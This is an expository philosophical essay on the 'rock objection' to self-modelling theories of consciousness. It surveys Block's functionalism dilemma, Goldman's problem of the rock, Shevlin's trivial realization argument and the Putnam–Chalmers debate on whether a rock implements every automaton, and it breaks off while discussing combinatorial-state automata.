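# The rock objection to self-modelling theories of consciousness

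## Functionalism, self-models and the argument about trivial systems

The rock objection is an argument against theories on which a system is conscious because it represents, or models, itself. Critics argue that very simple things, such as a rock, a thermostat or a ten-line computer program, also model themselves, at least in a loose sense of the word. Since hardly anyone believes that a rock is conscious, they conclude that self-modelling cannot be what makes a system conscious. The objection has no founding text. Philosophers arrived at different versions of it, some while attacking a particular theory and others while asking what it takes for a physical object to run a program, and an answer that works against one version can fail against another.

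In this debate, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like, for the system itself, to be in it. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example. Looking at a page, feeling the sting of a pinch and silently humming a tune all have a property that is missing from the early visual processing by which the brain works out an object's shape from the light on the retina. He adds that researchers have reached no consensus on a definition by measurement or by causes and effects. Without an agreed definition of that kind, no measurement can settle whether a rock is conscious, so the objection depends on people's judgement that it is not.

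### Functionalism and Block's dilemma

Most self-modelling theories are forms of functionalism. Functionalists hold that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever it is made of. Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) contrasts this with behaviourism, which considers only the pattern of inputs and outputs. For a functionalist, two systems that behave alike could still differ mentally, because their inner states might cause one another in different ways.

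Block illustrates the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. It has two states, S1 and S2. In S1, a nickel produces nothing and moves the machine to S2, while a dime produces a Coke and leaves it in S1. In S2, a nickel produces a Coke, a dime produces a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to S1. Only these connections define S1 and S2, so an engineer could build the machine from gears, relays or anything else that preserves them. Under a crude functionalism, S1 would be a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel. Block says no functionalist believes this. Functionalists make an analogous claim about a vastly more complex table of states, inputs and outputs.

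The general recipe starts from a psychological theory T that relates mental states to inputs and outputs. Replace each mental word in T with a variable, keep the words for inputs (I) and outputs (O), and define pain by the place it occupied:

x is in pain if and only if ∃F₁…∃Fₙ [T(F₁…Fₙ; I₁…Iₖ; O₁…Oₘ) and x has F₁₇]

Here F₁₇ is the variable that replaces "pain". The formula contains no mental vocabulary. Anything whose states stand in the right relations satisfies it.

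Functionalists count this openness as a strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism notes that if pain were identical with a type of neural state, no creature with a different kind of brain could feel pain, however similar its behaviour and inner organisation. Functionalists hold instead that mental states are multiply realisable, meaning that many different physical systems can be in the same mental state. Block argues that this counts against the identity theory because it is hard to think of any interesting physical property that all realisations of a given machine state share and nothing else has. A difference in material alone would not be enough, since wood and glass can have the same temperature.

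Block objects that the recipe leads to liberalism, his term for ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. His example is a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. An engineer could easily build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states that cause one another in the right order. The machine would satisfy the definition of pain that the recipe extracts from the toy theory, but it would feel nothing. A more elaborate theory does not obviously help. Block imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head, each of whom carries out one entry in a machine table that describes a real person. The body does everything the person does, but Block doubts that it has a mind.

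The natural repair is to base the definition on the detailed scientific psychology of human beings. The toy machine then fails the test, but so might Martians who reason and suffer through a different psychology. Block calls this opposite error chauvinism, which means denying mental properties to systems that have them. He argues that no version of functionalism avoids both errors. His more recent work leans towards biology. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about a new paper of his, Block thinks computational theorists neglect a viable alternative, that consciousness needs the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. This requirement would exclude rocks and short programs, but it would also exclude every silicon system in advance, which a functionalist would call chauvinism.

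The rock objection applies the charge of liberalism to functional definitions that centre on a self-model. The dilemma also carries over, because a theorist who tightens the definition of a self-model until it excludes the rock has to make sure that it doesn't also exclude infants and animals.

### Four self-modelling theories

A self-model is a state inside a system that represents the system itself or its own processing. Theorists who give self-models a central place disagree about what self-models are for, and in particular about whether one is necessary or sufficient for consciousness.

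Thomas Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, sets out the self-model theory of subjectivity. He denies that selves exist as things, and holds that what people call the self is the content of a transparent self-model, one that the system using it cannot recognise as a model. On this theory, a self-model is neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness. Metzinger lists constraints that a representation must meet to be conscious, and the minimal set yields only the presence of a world, now, without a self, which he calls "Selfless Snapshot Consciousness". A transparent self-model is necessary for the experience of being someone, but it produces that experience only in a system that already meets the other conditions for consciousness. Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, keeps to this view with the hypothesis that the experience of consciousness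 itself is a representation of tonic alertness, a functional property he distinguishes from felt wakefulness, and that this representation involves no point of view.

In *Attributing Awareness to Others*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2019) summarises his attention schema theory. The brain processes information, concentrates on some signals at the expense of others, and builds a simplified model of this concentration, called the attention schema. When someone looks at an apple and reports a subjective experience of it, the report draws on a model of the self, a model of the apple and the attention schema. The schema omits neurons and synapses because the brain has no use for such detail, so the person reports an inner grasp of the apple that has no weight, colour or working parts. Graziano states that this "is not a traditional theory of consciousness", since it explains why people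 claim to have experiences, not how experiences are produced. The schema is thus meant to be necessary for these claims, and sufficient for them when combined with the other two models and the machinery of report. Graziano finds the ideas behind illusionism sound (roughly, the view that phenomenal consciousness as people ordinarily conceive of it is an illusion), but he dislikes the word and prefers to call consciousness a caricature of attention, which is real. Whether the theory also offers a sufficient condition for phenomenal consciousness depends on whether the reader thinks the caricature is all there is to consciousness or takes the theory to be only about reports.

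Higher-order theorists begin from the fact that people perceive some things unconsciously. Patients with blindsight, who have lost part of the visual cortex, appear blind in one region of the visual field but guess accurately what is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes the theorists' shared proposal that a mental state is conscious when the subject has a suitable representation of being in that state. In David Rosenthal's version, the representation is a thought, usually itself unconscious, with a content like "I am in mental state M", and it must not arise by conscious inference. As the encyclopedia states the view, an experience is phenomenally conscious "when (and only when)" such a thought targets it, so the thought is both necessary and sufficient, given a first-order state of the right sort for it to be about. Rosenthal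 appears to go further and drop the requirement for a first-order state, so that a suitably caused thought that one is seeing red would be enough even if no perception of red existed. Other higher-order theorists regard this addition as optional, and they have a reason to be wary of it, because a trivial system can more easily satisfy a theory with fewer requirements.

Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, made the boldest claim of the four. *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism*, defines a model as a computational system that resembles a target system in some respect and that a modelling system uses to predict what the target will do. In a self-model, the modelling system is its own target. An office computer that lists itself in the furniture inventory and predicts its own replacement in six months already has one. McDermott does not suggest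 that the inventory program is conscious, because he thinks consciousness depends on what the self-model contains. He uses the term virtual consciousness for reliance on a self-model that represents the system's perceptions and emotions as having qualia (felt qualities), certain outcomes as better or worse in themselves, and the system's own choices as uncaused. He claims that virtual consciousness is identical to phenomenal consciousness, which makes reliance on such a self-model both necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. He concedes that the evidence does not exist yet and relies on a future cognitive science to provide it. He also accepts that a thermostat "that modeled itself in terms of sensations" would be conscious of heat, though an ordinary one is not.

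### The argument in three premises

The philosopher Henry Shevlin gives the tidiest statement of the objection in *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*. He targets any theory that identifies consciousness with a specific cognitive process, including higher-order thought theory, attention schema theory, global workspace theory (on which a mental content is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely) and integrated information theory (on which consciousness depends on how tightly a system integrates information). His premises refer to an unspecified "mechanism M". If we substitute a self-model for M, the argument against a theory T runs as follows.

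1. Sufficiency: if T is true, any system with a self-model of kind K is phenomenally conscious.
2. Realisation: the trivial system S has a self-model of kind K.
3. Verdict: S is not phenomenally conscious.

Therefore T is false.

The argument is valid. If T were true, every system with a self-model of kind K would be conscious, by the sufficiency premise. By the realisation premise, S has such a self-model, so S would be conscious, which contradicts the verdict that it is not. In symbols, with K for having the self-model and C for being conscious, the premises T → ∀x(Kx → Cx), Ks and ¬Cs entail ¬T. A defender of the theory has to reject one of these premises.

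The argument is valid only if K keeps the same meaning throughout, and informal versions tend to break this rule. A critic can read "self-model" strictly when interpreting the theory, as a rich model that the system uses, but loosely when describing the rock, as any part whose state varies with another part. The premises then concern different properties, and the conclusion does not follow. To avoid this mistake, we can distinguish two criteria. On the loose self-model criterion, any internal state that tracks or resembles another part of the same system is enough for consciousness. On a demanding criterion, a self-model is enough only if it has further specified features, such as richness, use in control or social content. None of the four theories above rests on the loose criterion, so refuting it does not refute any of them.

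The trivial system need not exist. Shevlin asks only that someone could "build or design" it, which is fair, because a claim that a mechanism suffices for consciousness covers any system that might have it. He does not work out a full design for each theory, and he notes that some of the theories lack the detail that would let anyone try. He therefore asks whether people should give up a theory if a trivial realisation of it did turn up. He expects that realisations will turn up, since the processes in question look separable from a system's drives, senses and general intelligence. His one finished example comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who showed in 2014 that a large array of XOR gates, logic elements that output a one when their two inputs differ, could have an arbitrarily high value of phi, the measure of consciousness in integrated information theory. That theory is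 not a self-modelling theory, and Shevlin admits that the result does not generalise by itself, but it does show that this form of argument has force against a theory precise enough to calculate with.

The argument does not affect theories on which a self-model is merely necessary for consciousness. Such theories are compatible with a rock that has a self-model and no experience, just as "every fire needs fuel" is compatible with an unlit can of petrol. Schwitzgebel lists ten possibly essential features of consciousness, and one of them, which he calls luminosity, includes the idea that experiences inherently represent themselves. If that is correct, a system without self-representation cannot be conscious, but it doesn't follow that a system with it is conscious. Metzinger's theory also requires more than a self-model, so a critic would need a trivial system that met his other constraints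 as well. The argument applies fully to McDermott's and Rosenthal's theories, and how far it applies to Graziano's depends on which of the two readings of his theory one adopts.

### Four versions, and the premise each reply denies

Writers use the label "rock objection" for arguments that differ in what the rock is supposed to be doing. At least four need separating.

In one version of the objection, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked why a thought about a perception should make the perception conscious when a thought about a rock does not make the rock conscious. The rock in this version has no self-model and is only the object of a person's thought, so the objection targets the higher-order theorist's claim about what a suitable representation does to its object. The usual reply denies the realisation premise, because higher-order theories cover mental states and a rock is not one.

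Another version of the objection interprets the rock as running a program. The atoms in a rock pass through an enormous number of arrangements. Under a permissive notion of implementation (the relation between a physical system and the program it carries out), one can pair these arrangements, in order, with the steps of a program that contains a self-model of any richness. Hilary Putnam proved a theorem of this kind. Requiring a more elaborate self-model doesn't answer this version, because the pairing works for elaborate programs as well as for simple ones. The reply is again that the rock doesn't realise the program, because a pairing is not an implementation. The Coke machine's table specifies what the machine would do for every combination of state and coin, including coins that nobody inserts, whereas a list of what the rock's atoms happened to do doesn't specify what they would have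 done in other circumstances.

The warm-rock version of the objection involves no interpreter. After a stone comes out of a campfire, heat flows from its core to its surface, so for some hours the surface temperature depends on the core temperature, and one part of the stone carries information about another. On the loose self-model criterion, this would make the stone conscious. The essayist Brian Tomasik goes further on his website Reducing Suffering, remarking that whenever one event influences another, someone could call the later event a "higher-order thought" about the earlier one. Defenders can reply in two ways. They can deny that the stone realises a self-model, since McDermott defines a model as something a system uses to make predictions, and nothing in the stone uses the surface to predict the core. Or they can accept the word "self-model" but deny that a self-model in this loose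 sense is sufficient for consciousness, because they never proposed that mere tracking was enough.

The remaining version replaces the rock with a small machine that has a real but tiny self-model. Shevlin imagines an engineer who connects a video camera to a processor that models the surroundings, then adds a monitoring unit with symbols for the processor's states, so that the unit can record that the system is in visual processing state V. Tomasik offers a short Python program that prints the question of whether it feels like something to see red and answers it with a rudimentary self-reflective function. He also describes JobTracker, an ordinary industrial program in the data-processing system Hadoop, which monitors the machines working for it and marks one as failed when its regular signals stop. The small network argument is another example of this version, with a neural network of a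 few units as the trivial system. These machines are harder to dismiss than a rock. JobTracker, for instance, uses the results of its monitoring to reassign a failed machine's work, so the complaint that nothing uses the representation no longer applies.

Defenders have tried all three denials against the small machine. A higher-order theorist can deny realisation by arguing that the camera's states are not perceptions and the monitor's symbols are not thoughts. Shevlin sees two weaknesses in this reply. First, it moves the question to what makes something a thought, and the engineer may be able to meet that standard too with a very simple machine. Second, it suits Rosenthal's theory better than Graziano's. "Thought" is an everyday notion that may well need an independent account, but theorists introduced the attention schema largely to explain consciousness, so they cannot so easily appeal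 to an independent account of what it is.

Those who deny sufficiency require a more complex self-model, or one that the system also uses to reason about other minds. They must then explain why the extra feature should matter to experience, beyond the fact that it excludes the small machine. Here, what Block called chauvinism becomes a real risk. Others deny the verdict and accept that the machine is conscious, perhaps only slightly. Giulio Tononi, the author of integrated information theory, answered Aaronson in this way, and McDermott's remark about the thermostat commits him to something similar.

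Shevlin describes another reply, for theorists who accept that the machine realises their mechanism and that it is not conscious. They can restrict the theory to human beings and use it only to sort conscious human states from unconscious ones. This also denies the sufficiency premise, since a theory confined to humans implies nothing about "any system". It is probably the safest reply, but also the one that leaves the most unexplained. If the mechanism accompanies consciousness in people but not in simple robots, people must have something else that the robots lack, and the theorist still has to find out what it is.

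## Why thinking about a rock does not make it conscious

In 1993 Alvin Goldman asked higher-order theorists why merely having a belief about a first-order psychological state (one about the world, such as seeing a tree, rather than about another mental state) should make that state conscious, when having a belief about a rock does not make the rock conscious. Brons (2017) quotes and analyses this question in *The Problem of the Rock and the Grammar of Consciousness*.

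Leopold Stubenberg named this the problem of the rock in 1998. Two years later Robert Van Gulick discussed a nearly identical objection, with a desk lamp in place of the rock, and called it the generality problem. The name fits because the argument depends on a generalization. People can think about almost anything, and in general their thoughts do not make those things conscious. A theorist who says that mental states are an exception has to explain why. Brons's reconstruction, with its unstated steps filled in, runs roughly as follows.

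1. A mental state is conscious if and only if someone has a thought about it or a perception of it.
2. Unless there is a good reason to treat mental states differently, what holds for them in this respect holds for everything.
3. There is no such reason, so a rock is conscious if and only if someone has a thought about it or a perception of it.
4. People think about rocks and see them, but rocks are not conscious.

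Therefore the first premise is false.

Brons slightly changes Goldman's wording because higher-order theorists speak of thoughts or perceptions, not beliefs, and because "be conscious" is more neutral than "become conscious". He also admits that the first premise leaves out the word "suitable", which every higher-order theorist would insert. Josh Weisberg's handbook chapter *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2020) gives an example of an unsuitable thought. A man who is angry without realising it may learn of his anger from a friend he trusts, and the anger may still not be conscious.

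The objection depends mostly on the third step. Water does not dissolve sand, but that does not show that it cannot dissolve sugar. Still, a chemist can explain which properties of sugar make the difference, and Goldman is asking for the same kind of explanation. Weisberg presents the demand as a dilemma. If representing a thing is enough to make it conscious, then representing a rock should make the rock conscious. If something more is needed, that extra factor may be wholly responsible for consciousness, and the representation may be irrelevant. The second half of the dilemma is too quick, since water is not irrelevant to dissolving just because the result also depends on the sugar. Even so, a theorist who relies on two factors has to identify the second and explain how they combine.

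### What is special about mental states

The usual answer, which William Lycan gave in 1996, is that a rock is not a mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the objector may find this trite. Rocco Gennaro developed the answer in 2005, in passages that Brian Tomasik quotes on Reducing Suffering. Gennaro argues that higher-order theorists are explaining what makes a mental state conscious, so they must hold that the object of the thought is special, as well as the thought itself. He offers two accounts of what makes a state mental, neither of which fits a rock. The state may have to play the right causal role in an organism, or it may simply be a certain kind of neural or biochemical process.

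Gennaro also has an account of how the two factors combine, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The senses supply information, and some of it gives rise to unconscious mental states. These become conscious when a higher-order thought applies concepts to them. For example, a person sees a blue house as a blue house partly because the thought applies the concepts "blue" and "house" to the perception. If this is right, a perception differs from a rock in containing sensory information for the concepts to organise.

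It is less clear why organising information with concepts should make it feel like anything. In *In Defense of H.O.T. Theory*, Gennaro says that asking how one unconscious thing could bestow consciousness on another is more like asking for a solution to the hard problem, which is why any physical process should give rise to experience. That is fair, since every theorist who tries to explain consciousness in other terms faces the same request. But according to the Stanford entry, whether any reply to Goldman succeeds for theories like Rosenthal's depends on this question. Restricting the theory to mental states explains why thinking about a rock does not make it conscious, but leaves open why a perception becomes conscious when we have a thought about it.

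The restriction also has to exclude Ned Block's variant of the objection, which replaces the rock with a state of the thinker's own liver. A patient with jaundice can think "I, myself, am metabolising bilirubin slowly" without the liver state becoming conscious. In their encyclopedia entry *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) answer that the thought has to arise spontaneously, and that human beings are not built so that a liver state can trigger one in that way. Their answer to Goldman's original case is that it is unclear what it would be for someone to be aware of herself as being in a rock state.

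The answer about livers is physiologically plausible, but it only explains why the problem case never arises. Suppose a surgeon connected a patient's liver to her brain so that she became aware of her bilirubin as directly as she becomes aware of being hungry. A theorist who limits the theory to mental states would still deny that the liver state was conscious. He could no longer appeal to what triggers the thought, so he would have to explain what livers lack.

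Tomasik doubts that anyone can draw the line between the mental and the non-mental sharply enough. He cites a 2013 news report that scientists had found tiny clumps of iron inside neurons in birds' ears, which may allow the birds to detect the Earth's magnetic field. The scientists had not yet established whether the clumps react to a magnetic field, but Tomasik argues that if the iron does take part in sensation, these miniature rocks belong to a bird's mental state. He then imagines the same particles outside the bird, sending the same information to its neurons by radio, and sees no important difference between the two arrangements.

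Gennaro holds that the higher-order thought and its object are parts of one complex state, so he finds it natural to require that the object be "in the head". Tomasik calls this requirement silliness, and asks about someone who meditates on a rock for hours, until it seems an intimate part of her thinking. The radio-linked iron makes location look like a poor criterion, and it is also a problem for anyone who identifies mental states with neural processes alone. It is a much weaker objection to Gennaro's other suggestion, that a state is mental because of its causal role. The iron has the same role in both places, so a functionalist can count it as part of the bird's mental state in both.

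The example also does not produce a conscious rock. A single neuron that takes part in a conscious perception is not itself conscious, and neither is a particle of iron, wherever it is. If a higher-order thought makes anything conscious here, it makes the bird's whole perception of the field conscious. The meditator's rock differs from both the neuron and the particle because it causes her perceptions without functioning as a perception. Tomasik would answer that there is no principled point at which a cause of a mental state becomes part of that state.

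### Joining a larger state

Van Gulick's own reply depends on that distinction between causes and parts. He holds that an unconscious state becomes conscious when it joins a larger, globally integrated brain state that includes an implicit awareness of being in the original state. A lamp cannot become part of such a brain state, however much its owner thinks about it. In a later paper, which Tomasik also quotes, Van Gulick says that the idea of a pencil or a stone doing so hardly makes sense.

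This improves on saying only that rocks are not mental, because a state that joins a larger one changes by acquiring new causes and effects, whereas a separate thought about it might leave it unchanged. But Van Gulick still faces Weisberg's dilemma. A global workspace theorist would say that wide availability in the brain is enough for consciousness without self-awareness, so Van Gulick needs a reason to keep the awareness. Making it implicit doesn't help because, as the Stanford entry points out, mental states always carry information about one another, and an animal's drinking implicitly represents its thirst. If that counts as awareness, every mental state of every creature may qualify.

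Weisberg and Rosenthal raise a related objection, that Gennaro's complex state is either just the old pair of thought and target under a single name, or a pair held together by some further "glue" that Gennaro has not identified. Van Gulick himself had warned more generally that a theorist can add conditions that sort the cases correctly without knowing why those conditions should matter. He called this the extra-conditions problem.

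Tomasik argues that being "integrated" is a matter of degree, so a rock that interacts closely with someone's brain would seem to be conscious to some small degree. He is happy to accept this conclusion. Van Gulick doesn't have to accept it, because a thing can interact closely with a system without being part of it. A violinist's playing depends at every moment on the conductor, for example, but the conductor is not part of the violinist. However, Van Gulick lacks an account of what makes something part of a system that is precise enough to settle unclear cases, such as the radio-linked iron.

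### Two senses of "conscious"

Brons thinks that there is nothing to explain, because the argument equivocates. Some verbs can do without an object, and the noun that remains may then play either of two parts. In "John is eating", John is the one who eats. In "the door opens", the door is what someone or something opens. "Flying" allows both, since the pilot is flying over Siberia and so is the plane. Brons argues that "conscious" works more or less like "flying". If Jake is conscious of his thought about breakfast, then Jake is conscious, and in a different sense so is the thought. Brons calls Jake agent-conscious and the thought patient-conscious:

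x is patient-conscious if and only if ∃y (y is conscious of x)

x is agent-conscious only if it is possible that ∃y (x is conscious of y)

Anything can be patient-conscious, but only a thing capable of awareness can be agent-conscious. Brons knows of no higher-order theorist who claims that a thought about breakfast is aware of anything, so the first premise must concern patient-consciousness. Goldman's argument then concludes only that someone is conscious of a rock if and only if that person thinks about it or perceives it, which is true and poses no problem for higher-order theories. The absurd conclusion that the rock has an inner life does not follow, because it concerns agent-consciousness and the premise does not.

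The distinction shows that the absurdity of a rock with experiences is not enough to refute higher-order theories, but it probably does not answer Goldman's question. Tomasik notes that in Peter Carruthers's version of the objection, the puzzle is why thinking about a perception should make it "light up" and become phenomenally conscious. If a conscious perception is only a perception that someone is conscious of, the higher-order theory is close to a definition and does not yet explain why the perception feels like something. Brons holds a view that would remove this problem. He thinks it is confused nonsense to suppose that a creature could be conscious in a sense that involves no object, but he says so in a footnote and does not defend it.

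Rosenthal had made a similar charge in 1997, accusing Goldman's side of assuming that being conscious is an intrinsic property, one that a state has independently of its relations to other things. Higher-order theorists hold that it is relational, so the objection would beg the question against them. Alex Byrne replied that the assumption is more likely to follow from the objection than to lead to it. Byrne seems to be right, because a critic can start from the observation that thinking about a rock does nothing to it, which requires no theory of consciousness.

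### How a mental life appears to its subject

Rosenthal's work offers a more radical answer, in which the higher-order thought does not have to change its target. He and Weisberg describe consciousness as mental appearance, the way a person's mental life appears to that person. They use this idea to answer a different objection, about higher-order thoughts that misdescribe their targets, but it also bears on the rock objection. In Rosenthal's theory, the thought that one is seeing red can suffice for consciousness without any perception of red. He and Weisberg compare the thinker to Macbeth, who is aware of a dagger that does not exist. If the thought can do this without a target, then its contribution in ordinary cases cannot be a change in the target.

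On this view, the thought "there is a rock" affects how the world appears to the thinker, and the thought "I am seeing a rock" affects how her own mind appears to her. Neither thought changes its object, so there is no exception for Goldman to ask about. The Stanford entry makes a comparable suggestion on behalf of theorists who treat higher-order awareness as a kind of perception. Seeing a rock gives it a subjective aspect in one sense, because the viewer sees it from a particular place and sees its colour but not its mass. An inner perception could give a perception a subjective aspect in the same way. Rosenthal's reply is the most complete of the replies to Goldman because it doesn't need mental states to have a special property that rocks lack.

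The higher-order thought theory does need a thought to be enough for experience, and pain makes that hard to believe. Block objects that we should not expect the mere thought that one is in pain to have the awfulness of pain. Rosenthal's counterexample is that some dental patients report pain under the drill although the relevant nerves are dead, and once they learn this they feel only the noise and vibration. Perhaps their fear makes them think that they are in pain, and that thought is enough for them to feel it. But the Stanford entry offers two other explanations that fit the reports just as well. The patients may be vividly imagining a pain, or their expectation may cause a real first-order pain.

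Weisberg and Rosenthal also appeal to change blindness, in which people fail to notice a conspicuous change in something they are looking at. A viewer can remain aware of the object as it was while the visual system registers its new appearance. This supports the claim that awareness can misrepresent a perception, but it does not show that awareness can occur without one, because the visual system is active throughout. Gennaro rejects the idea that an unconscious thought could produce an experience by itself, and objects that it abandons the original aim of explaining how a first-order state becomes conscious. Jacob Berger accepts something close to that consequence and proposes that consciousness is primarily a property of persons, not of their states. If he is right, Goldman was wrong to compare a rock with a mental state.

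### The question for self-models

Goldman's question about higher-order thoughts also applies to self-models, since we can ask why it should matter that a system represents itself. A floor plan on a museum wall represents the building it hangs in, but having the plan inside does not make the building conscious. Someone who thinks a brain's model of itself is different must explain what the model does for the brain that the plan does not do for the museum. Rosenthal can say that the model makes the brain's states appear some way to a subject. Graziano has an easier task, at least if his theory is only about reports, because he does not need the attention schema to add anything to attention.

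Goldman's argument gives no reason to think that a rock models itself. It would work equally well if the rock had no internal structure, so a stricter definition of a self-model does not answer it. A good answer to Goldman also would not rule out Shevlin's camera with its monitoring unit, where the representation and its object both belong to the machine. To show that a rock meets a self-modelling theorist's criterion, a critic would have to show that the rock contains a model of itself, which Goldman never tried to do.

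## Whether a rock can run the program of a mind

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every program of a certain simple kind. If he was right, a rock already runs programs that contain a self-model, so a critic of self-modelling theories does not have to find one among the rock's parts. Putnam aimed the result at computational functionalism, which Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* defines as the view that computations of some kind are enough for consciousness.

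The programs in question are finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Block's Coke machine is an example with two states and with coins as its inputs. An automaton without inputs is simpler, because each state has exactly one successor. To say that a physical object implements an automaton, we need some way of pairing the object's states with the automaton's. Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, sets out the most straightforward proposal, the simple mapping account. A physical system P implements an automaton M if there is a function f from the states of P to the states of M such that:

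whenever P is in a state p₁ with f(p₁) = m₁, and the rule of M leads from m₁ to m₂, P goes into a state p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂

This account does not restrict which physical states f may group together, and Putnam's proof takes advantage of that freedom.

### Putnam's proof and Searle's wall

David Chalmers reconstructs Putnam's proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996). Putnam chooses an automaton that alternates between two states, going through A, B, A, B, A, B, A over seven intervals. The physical system can be a rock between 12:00 and 12:07.

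Putnam first assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. He argues that electromagnetic and gravitational radiation from natural clocks reaches every ordinary object and leaves it slightly different at each moment. He then divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the collection of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s₂ the collection for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Because no total state recurs, the collections do not overlap. Finally, he defines the rock as being in state a when its total state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b when it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆. If f pairs a with A and b with B, the rock matches the automaton at every step.

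| Interval begins | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's physical state | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Putnam also argues that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. Someone who knew the laws of nature and every outside influence on the rock could work out from its state at one moment how it would develop over the whole period.

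The proof does not depend on the rock or on the alternating pattern. For a program with a million steps, we can divide the seven minutes into a million intervals and group the rock's states to match the program's sequence of states.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle reached a similar conclusion without a proof. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

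If pairing states is enough to implement a program, a rock can meet the conditions of any self-modelling theory that a programmer could write down. Suppose someone writes a program with an attention schema as rich as a human being's and runs it for an hour inside a simulated room, so that it needs no outside input. The run is a long sequence of states, which we can pair with the states of a rock over the same hour by Putnam's method. The rock would then have the attention schema. A stricter definition of a self-model would only change the labels we attach to the rock's states. The same rock would also be running a chess program and the minds of any number of other people. This standard of implementation therefore makes the realisation premise of the rock objection true for every computational theory of consciousness.

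### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that implementation requires more than a match with what happened. If the rule leads from A to B, the physical system must be one that would go from a state paired with A to a state paired with B, however it came to be in the first state. He calls this a strong conditional and compares it to a law of nature. An attraction between bodies that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, would not count as a law of gravity. Some critics complain that Putnam's groups are unnatural, since the states in s₁ and s₃ need have nothing in common. Chalmers does not rely on this complaint, because he doubts that there is an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could rule the groups out.

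The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it actually made. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that belongs to neither group. Putnam's all-knowing calculator can predict the transition only because Putnam tells it the outside influences on the rock during the next interval as well as the present one. Chalmers argues that this is illegitimate, because the present state is supposed to bring about the next one reliably, without our having to specify everything that will happen in the meantime.

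The rock also fails to reproduce transitions that the automaton's run never uses. Suppose the automaton's rule also leads from C to D and from D to E, but the machine never enters those states when it starts in A. Putnam's method pairs nothing in the rock with C, so there is no fact about what the rock would do in C. The rock therefore reproduces a trace of the automaton (the sequence of states from a single run) but not its rule.

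Putnam had anticipated an objection about counterfactuals, and answered that counterfactuals depend on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers replies that his conditionals do not need that notion, because they require the transition to happen in all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in the relevant state, whether or not those situations resemble the actual one.

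Chalmers then shows that a rock with two modest additions would satisfy even the strong conditionals. One is a clock, a part that goes reliably through a sequence of states whatever the surroundings do, and the other is a dial, a part that can be in any of many positions and stays where it is. He thinks most physical objects probably contain both, since radioactive decay may provide a clock and marks on a rock can serve as a dial. The state [i, j] is the one in which the clock is at i and the dial is at j. With the dial at 1, we pair [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on with the states of the actual run. If the automaton has a state C that the run never reaches, we pair [1, 2] with C, [2, 2] with D, the state that follows C, and so on, using a new dial position whenever a state is left over. Every strong conditional is then true, because if the dial had been at 2, the clock would have carried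 the system from C to D.

A rock with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that has no inputs. (The clock has to run indefinitely, or the last moment of the run would have no successor.) Chalmers accepts this result and concludes that inputless automata are the wrong kind of program for describing a mind. Their states form one track, or at most a few, each ending in a loop, and a wind-up toy can have that structure. A person, by contrast, would have acted differently if the world had gone differently.

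Automata with inputs are harder to find in a rock. Putnam claimed only that any object that produces the right outputs for the right inputs also has the right inner states, which would make functionalism collapse into behaviourism. Chalmers objects that Putnam again guarantees only the transitions that occur on the actual run, but requiring the right transitions for other possible inputs leaves a loophole too. Suppose that a system has a dial and records every input it receives. Each possible sequence of inputs then leaves it in a different physical state, which we can pair with the state the automaton would have reached after the same inputs. Chalmers gives the example of a machine that always outputs zero. With a dial and a recorder added, it implements a program that tests whether each input number is prime and then outputs zero in either case.

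This would be bad for self-modelling theories, although it would not make rocks conscious. Imagine two robots that behave alike, one that models itself and one that looks up its responses in an enormous table. If the second robot carried a video camera and a dial in its pocket, it would implement the first robot's program and so have the same self-model.

### Programs with separate parts

Chalmers says the problem is that these automata treat each state as a single label without parts. His solution is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose total state is a list of values, one for each of several parts. A rule determines each part's next value from the earlier values of some or all of the parts and any input. To implement such an automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the regions must influence one another as the rule requires.

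An automaton with ten parts, each of which can be 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 total states, and its rule gives a successor for each. A rock makes six transitions in seven intervals, so its history fixes six of the 1,024 transitions, or fewer if any repeat. At least 1,018 transitions would still need support from facts about what the rock would have done.

Despite the size of that number, a clock and a dial with enough positions would satisfy all the conditionals if each of the 1,024 total states were a single label. They fail here because no region of the system holds the value of, say, the third part, which depends on the readings of the clock and the dial together. Chalmers shows that if we drop the demand for separate regions, an automaton with parts becomes no harder to implement than one without them.

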